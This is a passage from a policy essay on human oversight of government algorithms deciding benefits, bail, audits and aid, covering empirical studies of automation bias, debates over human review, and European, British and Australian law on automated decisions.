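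A Senate committee reached a similar conclusion in an interim report in November. According to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), the committee called for immediate changes to the law to let assessors override the algorithm, and found that flawed scoring causes severe delays and pushes people into hospital or residential care too early. That is a stronger claim about harm than the Ombudsman made. The tool can't be responsible for every delay, since about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the new restriction on overrides took effect (ANAO, *Aged care single assessment system*).

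The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Who can use it will depend on how "exceptional" is defined. If a person must differ from nearly everyone else with the same condition, as in the English NHS, the route will exclude people with common problems that the tool leaves out, including many of the frail patients the geriatricians are worried about.

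The government has also set aside $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms, and has announced an independent review of how they set funding levels and priorities. It plans to publish the independent review's report in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the algorithm's levels with clinicians' independent judgments of the same people, Australia will have its first real estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

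## Do officials use their discretion well?

That comparison would treat the clinicians as the standard, but clinicians make mistakes too. Every hybrid design assumes that people do better than the system on the cases they take. Researchers have compared people with algorithms in surveys, courtrooms, tax offices and villages. Few of these studies looked specifically at novel cases, so it matters in each one whether the person had information that the system lacked.

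### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite good evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists documented it among pilots and medical staff long before governments used AI. A person can miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an omission error) or act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (a commission error). The Michigan investigators who accepted averaged wages as proof of fraud made commission errors. In a hybrid design, omission errors are probably the greater danger, because officials have little reason to open a case that the system hasn't flagged.

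Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three survey experiments. Participants in the Netherlands acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and told the others that consultants had. The two kinds of evidence always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

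| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Automation bias didn't appear in any of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's three experiments. Most participants rejected the score whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. But participants made only one decision, about three people, with a plain-language evaluation next to each score. An official who has seen a system get 500 cases right and has 40 files to clear by the evening might behave differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that perform well.

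The researchers also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In some versions of the later experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname. Among members of the public, 12.3% followed the score against that teacher, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch surname. This evidence is weak because chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time if surnames made no difference, and the gap shrank when the researchers left out people who had misread the task.

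Among civil servants the pattern was reversed, at 5.0% for the Moroccan surname and 8.3% for the Dutch one. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the government had resigned over the childcare benefit affair, and many mentioned it in their answers. They may have become more careful because of the affair. They may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned panel, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

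For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked more than 500 online workers to estimate how likely American criminal defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Workers who saw a statistical risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the score alone, and they couldn't tell when the score was wrong. The score also raised their estimates more for black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

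In 2021 Green and Chen published an experiment with 2,140 laypeople that bears more directly on public money. Some participants decided on applications for government home-improvement loans. Seeing a risk score made their predictions of default more accurate, but it also made them more cautious at any given level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A loan programme of this kind aims to improve homes as well as recover the money. Participants who saw the score gave more weight to recovering the money, although nobody had told them to change their priorities.

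People can also ignore good advice, particularly after seeing a system make a mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI in the courts, cites an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. So there seems to be no general rule that people trust machines too much or too little, but at least in laboratories, they are bad at telling which advice deserves trust.

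### When a person and a system do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To make different tasks comparable, the paper reports differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely performance varies. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

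The average conceals a sharp split. Where people alone did better than the system, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the system did better, adding a person made the result worse than the system alone, by 0.54. One research team in the sample had tried three tasks with the same screen layout and the same accuracy of AI advice, and two of them show the split clearly:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
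|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on themselves. If so, decisions improve when an agency sends officials the cases they understand better than the system does, and get worse when officials have to check everything.

The experiments provide little evidence about referral itself. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person saw the system's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, as a hybrid design does. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The main result is therefore evidence against routine checking of every output. Its size may also be slightly exaggerated, because the comparison is always with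 the best performer in each experiment, and some of these probably did well partly by luck.

Across these experiments, showing officials the system's reasons or its level of confidence made no significant difference to how many errors they caught, though agencies often hope it will help.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Real officials sometimes do much better than laboratory participants. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records. If the model predicts a very high risk that a child will end up in care, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

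A technical fault then caused the system to read some of the records as zeros, so it displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones that workers had seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The workers were evidently using information other than the displayed score.

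The recalculated score is only what the model would have predicted with the right data, and that prediction could be wrong. But the county also recorded what happened after the visit. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is good evidence that the hotline workers had picked out families who needed help.

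Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They set aside 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the mistaken ones, so they still investigated 57% of the families whom the system had flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of noticing when a score was too high. This bias may be sensible, since missing a case of abuse does more harm than an unnecessary visit, though such a visit can still harm the family.

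De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. Workers had heard the caller and could open the original records, which were still correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The second advantage won't last, because new staff will never have worked without the score. The result could resemble the Australian pension agency, which trained staff to trust its software's calculations.

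The fault was an ordinary data error and didn't make the families' circumstances novel. But the workers could correct it because they had information the score had left out, and an official might deal well with a novel case for the same reason.

### What bail judges know

In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many places the judge sees an algorithm's risk score and recommendation, and may override the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether overrides by judges in a large East Coast city made decisions more accurate. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so accuracy has a fairly clear meaning.

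Two problems make this hard to measure. First, a judge may override the algorithm because they are more lenient, not because they see the risk differently. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. Second, nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so the defendants a strict judge detains resemble some of those a lenient judge releases. The economists used the behaviour of released defendants to estimate the missing outcomes.

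The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

The successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants whose recorded data looked similar. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a new model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded data alone. The successful judges did better than the model that imitated them, so they must have been using something useful outside the data. The unsuccessful judges did worse than their model, which suggests that the extra information mostly added noise to their decisions.

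In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a violent offence while on release. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, although the successful judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These comparisons are only suggestive because, according to *Man and machine*, the sample had only 62 judges, and a tenth of that is about six people. To find its best decision-makers, an agency would have to measure their results, because their qualifications probably wouldn't identify them.

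An official who always looks at the same few facts may miss an unusual one as reliably as software does. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research by Dhami and Ayton, who could accurately reproduce British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few facts about each case.

### Bad overrides can outnumber good ones and still be worth allowing

The bail study averages over all of a judge's overrides, so it can't show how well judges handle novel cases. That average can mislead when novel cases are rare. Suppose an official sees 10,000 cases, 500 of them novel, and overrides the system in 80% of the novel cases, where overriding helps, and 5% of the routine ones, where it doesn't. That makes 400 useful overrides and 475 needless ones, so a reviewer who sampled the overrides would find that most were mistakes.

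Using the losses from the earlier example of perfect sorting, each needless override adds 43 points of loss (from 9 under the rule to 52 under the official's decision), and each useful one prevents 348. In total, the needless overrides add about 20,000 points and the useful ones prevent about 139,000. An agency that withdrew the power to override because most overrides were wrong would lose far more than it gained. This conclusion depends on mistakes in novel cases being much more harmful than mistakes in other cases. There is less reason to expect rare overrides to be so valuable in bail decisions, where one missed court date matters about as much as another.

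### Other courts, and the effect of blame

Judges elsewhere appear to have used their discretion better. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, concluded that the score's recommendations might be harsher than necessary. Giving judges the score didn't significantly improve their decisions, and following the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving decisions to the judges. The quality of the algorithm probably explains much of the difference between the two places.

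The same discretion can help one group and harm another. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Virginia's risk tool would have lengthened sentences for young people if judges had followed it, but they often didn't. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the gap between the two groups.

Some overrides have little to do with what the judge knows. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the negative consequences of a decision for the judge. One plausible consequence is blame, since a judge who releases somebody on a system's advice has an excuse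 if it goes wrong.

Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon went back to their usual habits, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. In a benefits office, an official who pays more than the formula amount may have to explain it to an auditor, while one who pays the formula amount to a family in unusual difficulty probably won't be questioned. Officials may therefore rarely override a formula because it is good, or only because departing from it is risky.

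### Restaurant inspections, tax audits and cash transfers

Governments allocate their staff's time as well as money, and several field studies have compared how well people and algorithms do this. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, evaluated a pilot in a city inspections department. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past hygiene violations. A more sophisticated one used a machine-learning model and online customer reviews. Both predicted violations substantially better than the existing method, and the simple one captured much of the benefit.

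But the better predictions didn't lead to better decisions, because inspectors often overrode the rankings. They did so partly to serve the department's other aims. For example, an inspector might visit several restaurants on one street to save travelling time. Kim and colleagues found that the overrides didn't substantially improve results overall, even though inspectors could have good reasons that the algorithm didn't take into account.

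Tax inspectors in Senegal chose audits far better than an algorithm did. In an experiment reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), inspectors chose half of the country's annual programme of tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place, and they detected 89% less evasion. They also didn't reduce corruption, although reducing it is a common argument for taking such choices away from officials. The researchers estimated that a machine-learning model would have detected only moderately more evasion.

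The Senegalese result has a weakness. Inspectors carried out the audits as well as choosing half of them, so they may have worked harder on the firms they had picked. But the result is also plausible because the country's data were recently digitised and incomplete. An inspector who knows the local businesses has a large advantage over an algorithm that has only their tax returns, and this advantage would shrink if the records improved.

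The best test with public money comes from Indonesia. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 640 villages to three ways of choosing who would receive a small cash transfer. In some villages, a formula predicted each household's consumption from its possessions and housing. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. The remaining villages used a hybrid, in which residents ranked the households and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

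The researchers defined poverty as consumption below about two dollars a day per person. By this measure, the formula misclassified about 30% of households and the village meetings about 33%, a difference too small to matter much for poverty in a typical programme. The hybrid did no better than the meetings. The researchers found no sign that local elites had steered the money to themselves. The rankings became less accurate as the meetings went on, presumably because people were tired.

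Villagers were happier with the results of the meetings, although these were slightly less accurate. The researchers concluded that villagers defined poverty differently, in a way closer to how families rated their own position. So some of the apparent mistakes were disagreements about who ought to get the money. A benefits agency that reviews its officials' overrides has the same problem, because it can't count an override as an error until it has decided what the payment is for.

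The Indonesian hybrid also differs from the designs in Germany and Trelleborg because it applied two methods to the same households, one after the other, and had no rule for sending unusual households to a person. Its failure to beat the formula is therefore weak evidence about how well referring novel cases to people works.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, drew on much of the research on bail and laboratory decisions to argue against the idea that a human check makes a government algorithm safe. He examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

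Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to spot its errors, which is harder than making the prediction. Explanations don't reliably help, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

Green's more original claim is that the promise of human oversight is itself harmful. It reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can introduce systems that nobody would accept without a human check. It also lets an agency advertise an algorithm as more accurate than people and then, when the algorithm fails, blame the official who didn't catch the error. Green's example is a man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial-recognition software misidentified him. The suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the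 chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. The agency would have to show in writing that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on discretion. If the agency relied on human oversight, it would need experiments, first with laypeople and then with its own staff, showing that people could oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written justification, and the agency would monitor overrides once the algorithm was in use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

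The proposal would have helped with some of the failures described earlier. If Australia's government had published a legal justification for averaging people's incomes under Robodebt, lawyers could have challenged it before the first letter went out. But approval depends on what the approving body is told, and the Robodebt plan that ministers considered left out the averaging.

### Replies to Green

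Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but treats it as an exception. It may matter more than he allows. Most of the evidence against human oversight comes from studies of crime prediction, often with laypeople who have no more information than the algorithm. The Allegheny workers and the best bail judges had additional information, which officials also need when they handle novel cases.

Green's remedy for missing information is also hard to apply to novel cases. If an algorithm leaves out something that matters to the decision, he says, the agency should change the algorithm or stop using it. This is right for a known gap, such as frailty in Australia's aged-care tool, but an agency that gave up every formula with possible gaps would have no formulas left.

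Green's framework also assigns a whole type of decision to people or to an algorithm, according to how much discretion it needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would sensibly give a child benefit scheme to the algorithm. However, a few families' cases will need much more discretion than the rest. A hybrid design can keep his demand for evidence by requiring the agency to show that officials decide the cases the system refers to them better than the system would.

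Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people have roles besides correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, treating somebody with dignity or slowing down a process that is too fast. An official who is poor at spotting bad predictions may still be good at these. This answers part of Green's argument, but it makes vague policies look worse, since officials can hardly do their job well if nobody has decided which of these roles they have.

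Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) raise a different problem in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. An overseer may not share the government's aims in choosing the system. An employment service might adopt an algorithm that offers more training to women who have been out of work, while the caseworkers who review its recommendations prefer to help whoever will find a job soonest. In the researchers' simulation on a standard dataset, a reviewer who could change only a limited number of recommendations still had a large effect on the outcome. They want agencies to tell reviewers what the policy is for, which takes few resources. Knowing the purpose of a payment would also help officials with novel cases, because it is often the best guide when the rules don't cover them.

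Green also accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat. People make better use of an algorithm if they have to record a preliminary decision before they see its recommendation. This is practical for a few hundred referred cases but not for a million routine ones.

### Could an AI system decide the novel cases?

Nearly all of these studies compared people with risk scores, formulas or AI from 2023 or earlier, and language models have improved greatly since then. A current model can read a caseworker's notes, the regulations and the parliamentary debates behind them in about a minute. If the notes mention that a disabled man's wife is having chemotherapy, the model can work out why that matters without a data field for it. So it is no longer safe to assume that only a person can deal with a fact that nobody anticipated.

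Tests of professional work suggest that models' judgment has quickly become useful. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) asked experts to compare models' work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including social workers and compliance officers. In September 2025, the best model's work was rated as good or better in 47.6% of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and later models are stronger. But the tasks came with instructions and the necessary files. In a novel benefit case, the hard part may be realising that the file is missing something and ringing the claimant.

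Legal experiments bear more directly on when to depart from a rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy didn't, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a dispute over which state's law applied to an accident, while federal judges had done so about half the time.

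These results are impressive for routine cases, where an agency mainly wants consistency, but they are harder to interpret for novel ones. The defendant's likeable character had no legal relevance, so the model was right to ignore it. When the law gives an official discretion, however, the official should often consider personal circumstances. A decision-maker that always follows the clear wording would award the disabled man £310 a week, because under that wording another adult lives in the house. An agency could instruct a model to consider the purpose of the payment instead, but neither experiment shows how well the model would do this.

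No published test seems to have given current models and experienced caseworkers the same benefit files, some containing an unanticipated fact, and let both ask questions before deciding. Such a test would not be difficult to run. A panel could agree on the right benefit amounts beforehand, and researchers could record who noticed the unanticipated fact and who got the amount right.

Until somebody does this, we can draw on the older studies. The people who beat the algorithms in Allegheny County, Senegal and the bail courts all seem to have had information that the algorithms lacked. A model that processes the hotline call or is used to interview the claimant would have much of the same information, so officials' advantage in accuracy will probably shrink. They will keep some of it where facts can be learned only in person, such as the state of a kitchen or a daughter's expression when somebody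 asks whether she can cope.

Replacing many officials with one model also changes how errors spread. When a hundred officials handle novel cases, their mistakes differ, and one official's odd decision may stand out beside a colleague's. If a single model handles all the cases, it may repeat the same mistake in every similar one. The agency would gain consistency, but it would need people to review a sample of the decisions. These reviewers could easily come to trust a model that is nearly always right.

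### Accuracy and accountability

Even if a model made fewer mistakes than any official, that would not settle who should decide. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* notes that people may want human decisions for reasons of morality and legitimacy, regardless of accuracy. A claimant can ask an official to explain a refusal, and an inquiry can question that official under oath and find out who gave the instructions. A model can also produce reasons, but only an official can be dismissed or bear responsibility for the result.

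In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied the views of people affected by algorithmic decisions. They interviewed 21 people who let holiday homes, then gave 223 participants a scenario in which a city looked for illegal holiday lets. Participants saw a person working with an algorithm as more capable and benevolent than an algorithm alone, and those who thought the decision-maker capable and honest also tended to consider the process fair. Earlier studies had found little or no such preference, so the result may depend on the setting.

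This gives agencies a good reason to involve a person, but it also supports Green's worry. The participants judged only a description, so they could not check whether the official did anything useful. They might have been just as reassured by a description of an official who approved every result without reading it.

Accountability doesn't require a person to decide each case. A minister answers for the work of thousands of officials without opening their files, and the head of an agency could answer for a model's decisions in the same way. That would be more honest than naming a junior official who has three minutes for each file and no real power to change the result. But the disabled man would have nobody to talk to about his wife's illness. If an agency keeps an official for this, the official needs enough time to listen to him and the authority to raise his award, even if the model would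 usually have reached the same figure.

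## Which decisions does the law reserve for a person?

Whether the disabled man can insist on such an official depends on where he lives and how the law governing his benefit is worded. Some legal systems require an agency to hear anyone whose circumstances its policy overlooked. Others bar computers from decisions that involve discretion, or restrict automated decisions that seriously affect people. Only some of these rules would bring a novel case to an official's attention, and fewer would let the official act on it.

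### Two older doctrines on public money

In the 1960s, a British statute provided that the Board of Trade "may" pay grants to firms that bought new machinery, which gave the Board discretion. To avoid paperwork on small purchases, the Board refused grants for any item costing less than £25. The British Oxygen Company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but they cost about £20 each, so it received no grant for them.

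The company took the dispute to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and lost. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications will develop a policy precise enough to call a rule. This is lawful as long as the authority will still listen to anyone with something new to say. The Board met that condition because its officials had considered the company's arguments.

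An applicant with something new to say has, more or less, a novel case. The doctrine is wider than the English NHS panels' test, because the applicant doesn't have to be exceptional to get a hearing. But the applicant has to raise the new point, and the authority may listen and still refuse. An agency that applied such a policy through an online form, with no space for comments and nobody to contact, would probably break the rule.

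Officials have a duty to listen because the statute gives them discretion. If parliament had written the £25 threshold into the statute, officials would have had no choice to make and so no reason to listen. Ministers who pay out money without any statute can also apply fixed criteria without exceptions. The Court of Appeal held this in 2006, in a case about a scheme that paid £10,000 each to British civilians whom Japan had interned during the Second World War, though it found that a criterion about birthplace indirectly discriminated on racial grounds.

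The American case *Heckler v Campbell* (1983) concerned disability benefits for people who can't do any substantial work that exists in the national economy. Vocational experts used to testify in individual cases about whether suitable jobs existed, and their answers varied. In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a grid. Each row lists a level of physical capacity, an age band, an education level and a type of work experience, followed by the result, "disabled" or "not disabled".

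Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid, had back trouble and high blood pressure. A hearing officer found that she could still do light work, and under the grid she therefore counted as "not disabled". An appeals court wanted officials to name particular jobs she could do, but the Supreme Court upheld the grid. It reasoned that the jobs available in the economy are the same for every claimant, so an agency can settle which jobs exist once, by a general rule. An official still had to establish the facts about Campbell herself.

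The regulations also limit the grid to claimants whom a row describes accurately. Because the rows measure physical strength, an official can use them only as a guide for someone whose main problem is depression or poor eyesight. Officials also shouldn't apply the age bands mechanically to a person a few months short of the next band. These provisions handle novel cases well, but they rely on an official to examine every claimant who reaches this stage. The judgment therefore supports full automation less than it may seem to, because the Court approved a formula for one question within a decision that a person made.

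### Discretion as the dividing line

In *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), lawyers from several legal systems explain how their courts would treat a hypothetical refusal. A restaurant owner applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus, and the platform tells her she is ineligible without giving a reason.

In Germany, the answer depends partly on section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. An agency may leave a decision entirely to a computer only if another law allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", an agency's leeway in judging whether a vague legal term fits the facts. If another law allows it, a computer may therefore award a bonus to every restaurant whose takings fell by 30%, but a person probably has to decide which restaurants are "of particular importance to local life".

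In the German answer, Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer explain that legislators didn't trust a machine to weigh competing considerations or interpret uncertain terms, so they allowed full automation only where the facts lead to a single lawful outcome. If a court overturns a refusal and the agency still has discretion, officials must decide again without the algorithm. The legislators' distrust is a weaker reason for this limit now that language models can interpret vague terms, but someone must still be accountable for the decision.

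Most German benefits fall under the Social Code instead. It lets a computer decide a claim unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case, which is also the test for income tax. Both the Social Code and the Administrative Procedure Act add a duty that closely fits novel cases, requiring an agency that automates decisions to take into account any relevant fact that the claimant states and the automated procedure would have missed.

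This duty brings the fact to an official but gives the official no new power. Suppose a German statute contained the formula for the disabled man's budget. An official who read that the man's wife was having chemotherapy would have to consider it, but would still have to award him £310 because the statute gave it no weight.

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, require each authority to decide in advance which features of a case call for case-by-case judgment. The authority may automate a decision if the case has none of those features or if an official has already assessed them. An official can therefore judge the one vague point in a claim and leave the rest to the computer, which is more flexible than the German rule. Officials must write the decision rules beforehand, so systems that learn their rules from data don't qualify.

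An advance assessment is poor at catching novel cases, because nobody has thought of the relevant fact. Finnish law compensates by requiring that anyone who receives an unfavourable automated decision be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct it. An official handles the request.

Estonian law also bars AI from making decisions where there is room for discretion, but the courts have hardly tested this ban. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, who wrote the Estonian answer for Zußner and Wang, describes two judgments of the Tallinn Administrative Court from December 2022 on tree-felling permits. Opponents of the permits argued that AI had made the decisions. The court held that the forestry authority remains responsible for a decision that a computer program proposes. It didn't have to enforce the ban because the authority had used electronic tools other than AI, which left its staff free to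 decide.

### Effects on the person, and risk

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them similarly seriously. The article doesn't mention discretion, and refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect whether the case is routine or novel.

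The GDPR makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The third matters most for public money, because a government that wants to automate a benefit can usually pass a law to authorise it. The GDPR guarantees human intervention under the first two exceptions but leaves the safeguards under the third to the authorising law.

French law concentrates on making agencies explain automated decisions. Maximilien Lanna writes in Zußner and Wang that, since July 2020, an automated administrative decision has been void if it doesn't mention the algorithm. When a claimant asks, the agency must explain which data it used, how it weighted them and what the algorithm did with them in her case. If an agency can't explain a model, it can therefore use the model only to support a human decision. A claimant may discover from the explanation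 that the calculation left out an important fact, but this doesn't entitle her to a different result.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a loophole, since an official could sign whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a score for sorting jobseekers into groups that would receive different support. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how heavily the employment service's staff would rely on the score.

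What officials actually do therefore matters more than whose name is on the decision. By this standard, a delegate who can only confirm an algorithm's inputs, as in Australia's aged-care system, would hardly count as the decision-maker.

The Court of Justice had been stricter in a 2020 case about automated analysis of phone and internet records. As Zußner and Wang note, the court required a person to re-examine each result before the authorities acted against an individual. A benefits agency that followed this principle could let software grant claims but not refuse them, as in the WISeR trial.

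The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules. Agencies can now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use specially protected data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The disabled man's care budget falls under these limits because it depends on his health, while a rent subsidy that depends only on income probably doesn't. Basing the limits on the sensitivity of the data is reasonable for a privacy law, but it doesn't reliably identify novel cases.

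Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system. An agency that uses one must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. They don't have to review every case, so they may never see a novel one. If they do, they can override the system but must still follow benefit law.

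The Act also does not cover much of the software that pays benefits. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt. Leonardo Parona, who considered the restaurant bonus under EU law for Zußner and Wang, doubts that the bonus counts as an essential benefit. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member governments both backed 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Under the Act, older systems in public use must comply by August 2030.

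| Law | When a person must take part | What happens if the applicant has an unanticipated fact |
|---|---|---|
| *British Oxygen* | The authority has a statutory discretion and the applicant has something new to say | An official must listen but may refuse |
| *Heckler v Campbell* | An official always establishes the facts about the claimant | The official decides individually if no row of the grid fits |
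| Germany, section 35a | The decision involves discretion or a margin of appreciation | The agency must consider the fact if the applicant states it |
| Finland | The authority foresaw a need for case-by-case judgment | The computer decides, and the applicant can request a correction |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision has serious effects and no exception applies | The result depends on the safeguards in the authorising law |
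| UK, 2025 Act | Usually only if the applicant asks, with stricter limits for sensitive data | The applicant can obtain human intervention afterwards |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An authority uses a high-risk AI system | An overseer can override the output, if one notices |

### Australia's computed disability budgets

While these European laws limit automation, Australia's parliament voted in 2026 to allow more of it. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The government wants to cut projected spending for 2030 from more than A$70 billion to about A$55 billion.

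Each NDIS participant has a plan with a budget. Software already helps draft and cost these plans, but staff can amend the draft. In September 2025 the government announced a new assessment tool, I-CAN. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) draws on an internal staff briefing to describe how the agency intended to use the tool.

An assessor holds a guided conversation with the participant and uses a questionnaire about personal circumstances and surroundings. People with complex needs may have further assessments, such as one for changes to their home. After the assessor checks the information with the participant, software generates the budget. The official who approves the plan can accept the assessment or request a new one with different inputs, but can't change the amount. A director told staff that the result was "not a recommendation".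 A senior manager added that staff wouldn't have to consider participants' independent medical evidence.

The agency expects the new method to reduce human error, make budgets more consistent and save participants the cost of medical reports. It also told Lyons that I-CAN was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that a person's involvement makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome. They have the better argument, which is close to the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment.

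The Administrative Review Tribunal can currently amend a plan itself. According to legal advice that managers described at the briefing, it would in future only be able to order the agency to carry out another assessment. If the tool doesn't take account of the fact that matters in a participant's case, the second assessment will produce the same budget. Lyons reports that participants brought 7,132 new cases in the year to June 2025, and that the original decision changed in 73% of cases. These figures show that appealing to the tribunal currently changes the outcome for many people, although, like the aged-care review figures, they don't measure the error rate across all plans.

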